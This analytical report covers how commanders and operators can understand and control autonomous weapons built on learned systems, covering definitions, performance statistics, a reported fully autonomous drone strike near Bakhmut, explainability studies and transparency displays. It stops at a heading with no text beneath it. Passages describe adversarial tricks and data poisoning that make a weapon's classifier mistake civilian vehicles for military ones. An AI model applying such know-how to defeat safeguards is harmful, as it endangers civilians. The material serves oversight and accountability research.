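# Operator interfaces for understanding and controlling autonomous weapons that learned their behaviour

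## The weapon, the commander and the interface between them

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the definition includes weapons an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without the operator's approval. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), states have not agreed on a common international definition, and the American one depends on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, so the 2023 definition may change.

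Academic writers often classify weapons by a person's place in the decision "loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and "human on the loop" with autonomous weapons that an operator supervises.

None of these terms depends on how the software was made. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that a weapon that uses machine learning to find a target is not autonomous if it leaves the attack to a person. A weapon can also be fully autonomous while running entirely on rules that programmers wrote. The hard case is an autonomous weapon that contains a learned system, meaning software that gets its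 behaviour from training on data or in simulation.

The commander decides whether, where and within what limits to use such a weapon, and answers for that decision, but something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the actual attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats it as the core problem that the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place of the attack. If the software is a learned system, the commander cannot make up for this by reading its rules, because nobody wrote any. The commander is left with the interface, the displays and controls through which people receive information from the weapon and give it instructions.

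### How software learns its behaviour

A gun that guards a fuel depot against attack drones at night might use a classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "drone", "bird" or "helicopter" to whatever the camera and radar pick up. To train a classifier, developers collect a large number of recordings and have people label each one correctly. They run a recording through a neural network, compare its label with the correct one, and shift the network's weights slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the error. The weights are numbers, often many millions of them, that set how strongly each signal inside the network affects the next. After enough rounds, the network gets most labels right, although nobody has written down how to tell a drone from anything else.

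A control policy is a program that turns a situation into an action, such as where to point the camera next. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning. The program tries out actions, usually in simulation, a scoring function rates the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) illustrates the scale of this training with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days, too many for any person to follow. The score also shows only that a move worked, not what in the position led the program to choose it.

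An engineer can't look up a finished network's reasons the way they could read a written rule. If the rule is that any object below a certain size and above a certain speed counts as a drone, anyone can read it and argue with it. The engineer can also print out the network's weights and, with enough patience, repeat the arithmetic by hand and arrive at the same label. But the same weights help label birds, helicopters and drones, no single weight stands for "has rotors", and the label depends on all of them together. Researchers have worked out what some parts of some networks respond to, but that is still a long way from a reason that a commander could check before an attack.

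Training also rewards a right answer regardless of how the system reached it. If most of the drone recordings came from cloudy nights, the label "drone" may depend partly on cloud, and testing on more cloudy nights would not reveal this.

People who call such systems black boxes conflate two complaints. The first is that the commander never saw the training and so doesn't know who labelled the recordings, which weather they covered or what the simulation left out. Developers can fix this by handing over their records. Feldman and colleagues ask for something close to this when they write that intelligent machines may never truly explain their actions but should reveal the sources from which they learned them. The second complaint is that nobody, including the developers, can follow the computation, and the records do not help with that. Only this second problem makes a system a black box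 in the strict sense, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its internal reasoning. A defence ministry that obtains the complete training records will learn a good deal about where the gun is likely to fail, but not why it fired at a particular object.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of a treaty, attributes the unpredictability of these weapons to their ability to adapt in real time. Adaptation does make them less predictable, but a network whose weights never change after it leaves the developer is just as much a black box.

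### Three decisions and a loop

The depot's commander has to decide whether to switch the gun on, what limits to set on its fire, and when to stop it, and each decision requires different information. Whether to use the gun depends on how it has performed against similar drones in similar weather, and on what would happen to the depot without it. The limits depend on local facts, such as where friendly helicopters fly and what a missed shot could hit behind the target. To stop the gun in time, the commander needs to know what it is doing now and have enough seconds left to act.

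Much of this work can take place before any target appears. Feldman and colleagues describe how US Navy crews prepare Aegis, a ship's air-defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and assembles "packages" of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate. The legal standard also supports preparing in advance. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a user needs enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack, and to limit them as the law of armed conflict requires. This standard demands less than knowing why the machine acts as it does, and an interface has a better chance of helping a commander meet it.

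The interface combines hardware and software, such as buttons, touchscreens, maps and alarms. Puscas describes how it works as a loop of input and output. In her example, an operator, the person who works the interface during use, enters coordinates, and the system returns coordinates and assessments, such as the likely damage to civilians and their property. At the depot, the commander draws a sector on a map and sets the hours during which the gun may fire. The screen then shows the sector, the objects the gun is tracking and the label on each. The commander notices that a public road crosses one corner, redraws the sector and checks the screen again.

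Much of what the screen shows comes from the learned system whose work the operator is supposed to check. When the classifier labels a helicopter as a drone, the screen shows a drone, and an operator in a bunker several kilometres away cannot see the aircraft directly. Puscas makes the general point that a remote operator's whole sensory connection with the machine runs through the interface. Simplifying the display will not necessarily help. She reports that many specialists in cognitive systems engineering think a simplified screen hides the complexity from the user without reducing it.

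### What the operator has to grasp

Situation awareness is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Puscas takes the standard account from a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which treats these as three levels, each depending on the one below.

At the depot, perception is noticing three objects to the north, with their height and speed, two labelled "drone" and one "bird". Comprehension is realising that both "drones" are heading for the fuel tanks, and that one of them may well be a medical helicopter that is due at this hour but is not on the list. Projection is working out that both "drones" will cross the edge of the sector in about forty seconds and that the gun will then fire on them. An operator without the flight schedule could read every symbol on the screen correctly and still not realise that one of the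 targets might be the helicopter.

Endsley's scheme covers awareness of the weapon as well as the airspace. Puscas adds that an operator with enough situation awareness can tell when events exceed what the automation can handle, or when it is performing incorrectly. Stress, workload and poor sensors reduce that awareness.

Situation awareness belongs to a person. Puscas borrows from the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and his colleagues three properties that the machine and its interface need in order to support it:

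- Observability is the ability to monitor the system's status. The depot screen has it if the operator can see which object the gun is tracking and whether automatic fire is on.
- Predictability means that people can understand how the system behaves, well enough to anticipate it. Here the operator would need to know how often, in earlier trials at night, the gun labelled helicopters as drones.
- Directability is the ability to influence the system. The operator can cut the helicopter's flight path out of the sector, or order the gun to hold fire.

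A weapon can have any of these without the others. The depot gun might have an excellent screen and a stop button that always works, yet its operator might still have to guess whether it will fire on a helicopter flying without lights. A black box does most harm to predictability. Engineers can add a status display and an off switch to a system that nobody understands, but they cannot make it predictable. If people cannot read the gun's reasons, they have to infer what it will do from what it has done before, and that inference is reliable only to the extent that conditions tonight match those on earlier nights.

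### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues start by asking what people can do about a weapon whose exact attacks they will not choose. They propose combining three kinds of control, and UN discussions on autonomous weapons have since used much the same list.

Control over the weapon's parameters of use restricts its task and type of target, limits when and where it operates, constrains its effects and provides for deactivation and fail-safes. The depot gun, for example, may fire only at drones, within a set sector of the map and during permitted hours. For control over the environment, the commander closes the public road at night and asks the air force to route its helicopters elsewhere, so that a mistake by the gun would endanger fewer people. For control through human–machine interaction, the operator supervises the gun from a screen and intervenes where necessary.

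The ICRC (2022) later proposed similar measures. For autonomous weapons it would not prohibit, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons may be used. It also wants effective supervision and timely deactivation.

The first two kinds are attractive for a black box because they do not depend on anyone understanding it. A closed road protects drivers whatever happens inside the network. Boulanin and colleagues make a related claim, that their measures are not tied to specific technologies. That holds better for some limits than for others. A clock can enforce the permitted hours and a position sensor the permitted sector, both without help from the classifier. But a limit such as "fire only at drones" relies on the classifier to decide what counts as a drone, so it fails when the classifier does.

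Control through interaction lets people respond to events the plan did not anticipate, such as the helicopter changing its route or a family driving round the barrier. Puscas sees the interface as the means of stepping in when this happens. Control through interaction is also the most fragile of the three kinds of control, because it needs a working link, a few spare seconds and an operator who is paying attention.

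### Accepting and rejecting what the machine puts out

An attentive operator still has to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Researchers measure this with the hit rate, which is the share of correct outputs that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that a person rejects. (A "hit" here does not mean striking a target.) Suppose, using invented figures, that the depot gun labels 100 objects as attack drones over some months, that 90 of the labels are right, and that the operator responds as follows.

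| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct (90) | 86 | 4 |
| Label incorrect (10) | 7 | 3 |

The hit rate is 86 out of 90, or about 96 per cent, and the correct rejection rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent. Overall, the operator made the right call 89 times in 100. An operator who accepted everything would be right 90 times in 100, with a perfect hit rate, but would have a correct rejection rate of zero and let the gun fire on all ten of the wrong objects instead of seven. The correct rejection rate is therefore the better measure of the risk to the helicopter. It has to be reported with the hit rate, because an operator who rejected everything would score 100 per cent on it and leave the depot undefended.

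Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It typically produces a high hit rate and a low correct rejection rate. The same pattern can also occur when the screen gives a conscientious operator nothing to check the label against. Training might reduce the bias, but it will not help an operator whose screen lacks that information.

In the best-known case, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship with the Aegis system, shot down the civilian airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Puscas attributes the misidentification both to an overcomplicated display, which gave the controllers the impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and to overconfidence in Aegis, which kept the crew from challenging the identification. Feldman and colleagues also count trust in the system among the causes of friendly-fire losses to Patriot missiles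 in Iraq. These cases are old and neither involved a modern learned system, but operators of learned systems can also misread a display or trust the system too much.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to act to accept a target, for example by pressing a button. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon accepts a target by doing nothing, so the result is the same whether they agree with the choice or aren't paying attention.

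### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test in which no operator could accept or reject targets. He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres, in about ten minutes, to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. There they entered what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI identified and attacked targets by itself. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports these details from the interview and quotes him describing the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

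The evidence for the strikes is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which dates the test to around the middle of 2024, traces the whole story to Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. No footage shows the strikes. People sent piloted drones over the area afterwards, found the dead and the wrecked truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible. That inference is weak because many other weapons could have killed soldiers around Chasiv Yar in 2024.

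If the account is right, it is fairly clear that people chose the area, the number of drones, the moment of launch and the point at which the autonomous mode would begin. They also decided the type of target by leaving it unrestricted. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". After that they could affect nothing. There was no video and, he said, "no connection to the drone at all", a remark also quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If a soldier had tried to surrender or a civilian had walked into the area, the launching side would not have known and could not have called the drones back.

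The launch crew therefore had some control over parameters but none through interaction. Any knowledge they had of who was in the area dated from before take-off. Observability and directability ended when the link did. On predictability, Kokhanovskyy's "everything" is a prediction of sorts, but the test gives it little support, because the piloted drones could find what the weapons had struck but could not show what the weapons had passed over.

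Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that human control over drones on such jammed missions shrinks to an illusion. That slightly overstates the case for Bakhmut, where people did set the area. His narrower point, that only the inputs made before launch still count for liability once a drone loses its link, is more convincing. The question of liability came up again in July 2026, when a Russian drone with no operator link missed the propane tanks it was meant to hit and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia (Yildirim, 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). According to Small Wars Journal, investigators are likely to struggle with such cases because a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, but commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they employ.

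Kokhanovskyy says his side never used the mode more widely. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a military commander whose pilots use only semi-autonomous drones, with people making the key decisions. It adds that nobody has established how the ten quadcopters compared with human pilots at choosing and attacking targets. Ukraine's rules require a person to verify the target before any strike, and Kokhanovskyy said he "would love to operate without that restriction."

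## Performance records and samples of behaviour

The test near Bakhmut produced a performance record of a single mission. A performance record consists of the results of tests and past use, and the conditions of each. For a black-box system, the record is usually the best evidence a commander has. Its value depends on how many trials it covers and on whether their conditions and software resemble those of the planned mission.

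### From the trial to the screen

The depot gun's record begins in simulation, where its developer can run tens of thousands of nights in a week. The developer put every object into the scene, so it always knows whether a label was right. But a simulation contains only what its programmers thought of. If none of them thought of rain on the lens, the log will include no nights with it, however many nights the developer runs.

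Range trials use the real lens and real rain, but they cover fewer situations. Test staff fly the few types of drone they own, over ground they have cleared of people, on paths a safety officer has approved. They can send a helicopter past only when the gun is unloaded, and each pass uses up flying hours. The trials therefore rarely test for the mistake that matters most at the depot.

Missions provide more varied cases, but the correct answers aren't known in advance. Someone can examine the wreckage if the gun fires, but if it holds fire, the object flies off and nobody finds out whether it was a bird or a scout drone. Commanders also tend to use a weapon where they expect it to do well, so easy nights are overrepresented in the log. Feldman and colleagues want weapon systems to record their inputs, the alternatives they considered and the actions they selected, in enough detail for people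 to trace an error afterwards. They expect machines to fight so fast that people will be able to analyse most engagements only in hindsight. Such a recording at least lets the depot's staff replay a bad night and add it to the record with the correct labels.

Someone then condenses these records into a line on a screen, such as "99.7% success in 12,400 engagements". The line pools simulated nights with real ones and omits the weather, the software version and the definition of success. The person who compiled it may also have emphasised the system's strengths. One expert whom Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and struggle to be open about its weaknesses. A commander with four minutes to decide can't read a test report, so some loss of detail is unavoidable. Statistics can help designers choose which parts of the record to keep on the screen.

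### What a clean record can support

Suppose the gun has never failed in testing. Its true failure rate, *p*, might be zero, or it might be small but above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of test programmes of the same length.

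Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

If the testers spread those 300 trials evenly over five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, each of the 20 combinations gets 15 trials, and 15 clean trials give a bound of about 18% on the failure rate. (The shortcut gives 20%, because it runs slightly high when *n* is small.) The 1% figure is still correct as an average over the mix of conditions the testers chose, but the depot's commander has to defend the depot in one combination at a time. If the gun fails one time in ten in fog over woodland, it has about a one in five chance of passing all 15 trials there.

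A bound of 18% is too optimistic for a commander who wants to rely on the whole table, because each of the twenty bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident that all twenty hold at once, an analyst would have to raise each to about 33%. Lowering the bound for every combination to 1%, each at the ordinary 95% level, would take about 6,000 trials instead of 300.

An analyst can reduce these numbers by assuming that similar conditions produce similar results, so that trials in light rain provide some evidence about performance in heavy rain. That assumption is often reasonable for a machine whose physics engineers understand, but it is a guess for a black box, because nobody can say which features of a rainy scene the label depends on.

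The count *n* must also include only trials in which the failure could have occurred. If a helicopter appeared in 12 of the 300 trials, only those 12 are evidence that the gun will not fire on helicopters, and the bound is about 22%. The trials must be independent. Three hundred passes by the same two drones over the same field on one clear night are closer to a single trial repeated 300 times.

The display should therefore break results down by condition and give the number of trials beside each. With invented figures, part of the depot's screen might look like this:

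| Condition | Trials | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night, open ground | 150 | 0 | 2% |
| Rain, open ground | 60 | 1 | 8% |
| Fog, open ground | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Fog, woodland | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Snow | 0 | – | no evidence |

The gun's record is much better established in rain than in fog, but a screen that listed only success rates would put rain at the bottom, with 98% against 100% for both kinds of fog. The empty row for snow also matters, because a commander who never sees the word "snow" may not think to ask about it.

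### When the conditions change

All these bounds assume that future nights come from the same mix of conditions as the trials. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use, breaks that assumption. More trials under the old conditions don't fix this. Three thousand desert trials without a failure lower the bound for that desert to 0.1% but provide no evidence about performance in a pine forest.

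A 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, gives a military example. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, initially had training data mainly from Afghanistan. When staff tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use, and they had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The paper argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions and takes the story from a podcast interview, but the story is plausible. Maven passes its findings to human analysts, who could notice that the results were poor. An autonomous weapon with the same gap in its training could have attacked before anyone noticed.

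According to ARI, a system in this position gives wrong answers confidently, and neither it nor its operator can reliably identify them at the time. If that is right, the confidence score beside a label is a poor substitute for a record of how the system has performed where it is being used.

Every weapon trained or tested in a simulator faces a distribution shift when it is used in the real world. Testers can measure part of this shift by recreating passes flown on the range in the simulator, with the same drones, light and wind, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates agree, testers have some justification for using simulated results to fill in similar conditions that were too expensive to fly. The comparison cannot reveal anything about conditions missing from both the simulator and the range. If it had never rained on the range, for example, the simulator would have passed the check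 even though its simulated camera lens is always dry.

Unlike the weather, an enemy can study the gun and look for conditions that make it fail. A failure rate of 1% averaged over many nights could mean that the gun fails at random once in a hundred passes, or that it fails every time a particular feature is present and that feature appeared in one trial in a hundred. An enemy who discovers the feature can supply it every night, which raises the failure rate to 100% without any change in the gun. ARI cites a well-known demonstration in which researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system took it for a speed limit sign. Feldman and colleagues point to a person who defeated an image classifier by wearing a printed picture. They add that a weapon built on a publicly available model may share that model's weak points, because adapting a model to a new task changes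 only a small part of the network.

Tampering with training data, known as data poisoning, is harder for testers to catch. An adversary alters the data so that the trained system consistently mistakes one class of object for another, such as civilian vehicles for military ones. If testers draw their test cases from the same data, the answers they use to score the system may contain the same error, in which case the performance record will not show it.

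The statistics in a performance record are therefore more reliable for natural conditions than for an intelligent opponent. Testers can partly compensate by employing people to attack the system and adding the results to the record. But the number of trials without a failure then depends as much on the attackers' ingenuity as on the gun's reliability.

### When the software changes

Suppose the depot gun fires on a helicopter during an unloaded trial, and the developer retrains the network with more pictures of helicopters. The new version may well do better on helicopters, but retraining can make the labels for birds and drones worse because they depend on the same weights. The 300 trials tested the old version, so their results may not hold for the new one.

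Developers can recover some of the evidence without new trials by running the new version on recordings of the old ones. This works for the classifier, because a recording of a drone stays the same whichever program labels it. It works less well for a control policy, because a program that pointed the camera elsewhere would have collected different pictures. If the developer used the recorded failures for retraining, good results on those recordings show only that the network has learned those particular cases. Fresh trials are needed to show whether it has learned anything about helicopters in general. An on-screen record therefore needs to give the version number and list the current version's trials separately from those of earlier versions.

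A system that goes on learning after delivery has no fixed version to test. Puscas reports that such a system will learn differently in training and in operations, that its internal changes are often opaque even to its developers, and that this makes it hard to give operators a stable model to train on. Continued learning also makes it hard to build a stable test record. Two guns that left the factory identical will run different programs after one spends a month by the sea and the other a month in the mountains. Results from one are weak evidence about the other, and a record for the whole fleet can't be relied on for either.

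Letting a weapon change can be useful. Feldman and colleagues want people the users know to train a system in the setting of the current deployment, so that it reflects the local rules of engagement. They also want developers to revise or rebuild models regularly, so that an enemy who captures one cannot rely on what it reveals about the rest. But each rebuild also leaves the commander without a record of how the new model behaves. For a weapon that attacks without approval, the safer compromise is probably to freeze the software during deployment, collect recordings, retrain at intervals and repeat the trials before release. A frozen system will still repeat its errors until the next release, and the enemy may discover them before then.

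### Clips in place of scores

A commander can learn little about what the gun tends to do from even a careful table of failure rates. Watching it would help, but a gun at a fuel depot does nothing on most nights, so computer scientists have looked for ways to select the moments worth watching.

The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning, many of which estimate how much score they will collect from a situation *s* onwards if they take an action *a*. Researchers write this estimate as Q(*s*, *a*). HIGHLIGHTS defines the importance of a situation as the difference between the best and the worst available action:

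I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

I(*s*) is small when the sky is empty, because it hardly matters whether the camera turns left or right, and large when an object reaches the edge of the sector and the choice is between firing and holding fire. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games, kept the five most important moments and showed each in a 40-step clip to give the viewer context. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already chosen, so that the summary is not filled with five nearly identical escapes.

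Forty people recruited online compared computer players of a Pac-Man game, which had been trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 rounds so that one was clearly best. They watched clips of two players at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with clips chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS method as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and a version that chose more varied clips did better still on the hardest comparison.

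The opening clips did worst in the comparison that should have been easiest. Viewers saw the best player take risks early on and concluded that it would soon die. A commander who judges a weapon by the first twenty minutes of a demonstration could be misled in a similar way. Viewers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the middle comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary do not realise what it omits.

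*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, a Berkeley study by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), compared showing people selected moments of a program's behaviour with showing them a success rate, the kind of figure that usually appears on a screen. It calls a state critical if the program estimates that the best action is much better than the average one. In the first experiment, 72 people judged a program that played the video game Pong. One group read only "this policy wins in 95% of cases", and the others saw sets of critical states, some with a planted error. People who saw the program take a wrong action at a critical moment trusted it much less than people who saw only correct actions. Trust ratings did not drop significantly when the set omitted a situation that should have been critical or included one that should not have been. Almost half the people who had seen only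 correct behaviour still chose to take control at a critical moment when there was no need.

The second experiment used two trained driving programs with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 time steps and one per 640. The slightly worse program failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle, a difference the crash rates did not show. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each program, a minute of ordinary driving, or about ten random moments, and then said when they would take control. Only the people who had seen critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse program than from the better one. They also left both programs in control more often than the other groups did. This is desirable if the programs are reliable enough, but a display that raises trust in better and worse programs alike calls for caution when the system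 is a weapon.

Both methods rank moments by the program's own estimates, which is their main weakness at the depot. Suppose the scoring in training never penalised a shot that hit the road behind the target. A moment with a car on the road would then rank no higher than one without, and the commander might see five clean hits, all with the road empty. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poorly trained programs may fail to single out the moments that people would find important, so the summary is least reliable where a commander most needs it. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a later paper on comparing programs, adds that programs that act alike at the important moments can have similar summaries even if their overall ability differs widely.

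One remedy is to let the commander choose the moments. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users query a program's behaviour, get matching video clips and follow up a suspicion with another query. At the depot, a commander could ask for every clip with a vehicle behind the target. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes generating situations in which the program rates a given action very highly, then checking whether the action makes sense in them. For a gun, the obvious action to test is firing. If half the generated scenes contained helicopters, the commander would learn that the program may favour firing when helicopters are present, which a success rate would not show.

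Another remedy is to describe the behaviour in words. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) logged 50 rounds of a program moving through a simple grid world, turned the log into text and had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarise the patterns. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning confirmed about 82% of the points in the summaries. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS clips, but their success at matching a summary to the right program did not differ significantly between the two formats.

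The language model was given only a log of situations, actions and scores, so any reason it gave was inferred from behaviour. Some participants nevertheless praised the text for explaining why the program acted as it did. At least one claim in the text, that a program frequently checked for walls, did not match anything the experts had observed. Newer language models would probably make fewer errors, but their explanations would still be inferred from the same kind of log. A written summary can help a commander find relevant clips, but it is a poor replacement for watching them.

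### Reviewing what happened

After a mission, the depot's staff can examine the events themselves, which are better evidence than a sample of behaviour. The US Army developed the after-action review for human units. A facilitator takes the participants through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to change. Because a learned system cannot take part in the discussion and answer questions, researchers have adapted the procedure.

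*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a structured after-action review, adapted for AI, with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They all watched a program lose a game based on StarCraft II and looked for faults in its reasoning at two points in the game. They could all see the program's predictions of the next moves and their outcomes. Thirty-three followed the review, writing down what the program had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change, and then working through the predictions one row at a time. The other 32 searched however they liked.

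The researchers had selected ten faults in advance and exaggerated some to make them noticeable. People with the structured review found 23% of them on average, compared with 8% for people without it. Of the problems reported, 18% were real faults in the review group and 12% in the other group. For each of the ten faults, more people found it with the review than without, so the benefit did not come from one or two easy faults.

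This is a large improvement from a low base. Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports were false alarms by the researchers' count. They also had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision, and the program displayed its predictions, which many black boxes do not do. A review team at the depot should expect to find only some of the gun's faults, and shouldn't count a review that finds nothing as another clean trial.

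A review can also aim to improve the operator's performance. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), a study with US Army co-authors, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues had 66 people supervise two self-driving ground vehicles in a simulated search. Participants took over when a vehicle got stuck and corrected it when it marked the wrong object. Between two runs, an experimenter reviewed four moments with them. One group saw a replay that used colour to mark hazards and to show whether the vehicle was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. The replay also showed the participant's own inputs. A second group saw a plain screen recording, and a third heard a spoken description.

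All three groups did better on the second run, with no significant difference in performance between them. No group went without a review, so practice alone might explain the gain. The replay led to a larger improvement in situation awareness, which the researchers measured by freezing the simulation and asking about perception, comprehension and projection. The benefit was clearest among people who started with low scores. An annotated replay may therefore help new operators most, although this experiment gives no reason to expect better decisions from it. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a similar tool for explaining a program's part in a joint task afterwards.

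### Practice before use

Operators can also gain their own experience of a weapon before they depend on it. In a simulator, the depot's operator could face more helicopters in an afternoon than in a year of duty. Puscas argues that training should cover how a system changes from one environment to another and where it is most vulnerable, and that instructors need to consider how often to update the training. After a weapon is retrained, an operator who learned how the old software behaved may be worse off than a newcomer, because the old expectations still feel reliable.

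A field test at the US Naval Postgraduate School examined whether a more active kind of practice would affect trust. For the master's thesis *This Is My Robot*, Yurkovich (2020), a Marine Corps major, had 40 participants play a serious game (a video game made for instruction) about an autonomous ground vehicle. One group learned what the vehicle could do, while the other "trained" its behaviour in the game. Both groups then worked with a real vehicle while doing a second task that competed for their attention, and could choose between autonomous and remote control. The measures included a trust questionnaire, how often and how long participants looked at the robot's screen, and how well they did on the second task.

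The people who trained the vehicle spent significantly more time in the game. In the live task, the two groups did not differ significantly in the indicators of trust or in performance on the second task. Yurkovich saw a possible preference for the user-trained vehicle in the time people spent and in their choices of control mode, but called for further studies. With 40 people in two groups, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still counts against the idea that a few sessions of shaping a robot's behaviour will transform how people work with it.

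Trust is also an awkward target for training, because trusting the depot gun more helps an operator only if the gun is reliable in that night's conditions. A more useful exercise would follow Khanna and colleagues, who had participants predict the program's next move before they saw it. The depot's instructor could stop the simulation as each object approaches, ask the operator whether the gun will fire, and score the answers separately for clear nights, rain and fog. An operator who predicts well in rain but no better than chance in fog would learn to distrust the gun in fog, and the commander would learn that the operator can't reliably judge it in those conditions.

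## Displays of plans, reasons and expected results

A transparency display helps the operator judge a single case by showing the system's current plan, its reasons and the results it expects. Practice can teach an operator that the depot gun does badly in fog, and a performance record can show how well it has done on similar nights, but the operator still has to judge the object approaching now. With the display, the operator can compare the gun's plan, reasons and expected results with information the gun may not have, such as a radio call about a late helicopter.

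### Three levels of information

Much of the military research on these displays uses one scheme, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed it for the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is a robot or program that acts with some independence. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and asks what an interface has to show about the agent at each. An invented screen for the depot gun might look like this:

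| Level | What it covers | Lines on the depot screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Tracking object 3, label "drone", 120 m high. Plan: fire when it crosses the sector edge in 40 seconds. |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints behind the plan | Size, speed and flight path fit "drone". Inside permitted hours. No friendly flight on the list. |
| 3 | Projected results, chance of success and uncertainty | Destroyed before it reaches the tanks: 8 times in 10. Debris falls east of the road. Uncertain: fog hides part of the outline. Assumption: the flight list is complete. |

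Suppose the operator has just heard that a medical helicopter is on its way. From level 1 alone, they know little more than that they have forty seconds. The level 2 line about the flight list shows them that the plan relies on a list they now know is out of date. The same weakness appears in level 3 as an assumption, and the line about debris gives them a reason to ask who is east of the road.

Designers can show much of a plan, and the reasons for it, without text. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it. In another design, vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and vehicles that lack the right equipment have fainter ones. The operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the closest vehicle.

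Chen and colleagues think a display does not always need all three levels. An operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and the expected result. That would suit a gun whose operator has forty seconds to act. However, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, that nobody had tested the idea.

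Chen and colleagues also advise designers of military displays to express outcomes as chances of success, because people who think in terms of losses tend to take more risks. That advice is doubtful for a weapon, because a figure like "8 times in 10" omits the worst outcome, which at the depot is a hit on a helicopter.

Their argument about trust is more convincing. They do not expect a more transparent display to increase trust, since a display that shows a system is unreliable should make people trust it less. Higher trust ratings are therefore not evidence that a display works, and researchers have to look instead at what people accept and reject.

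### Judging better or agreeing more

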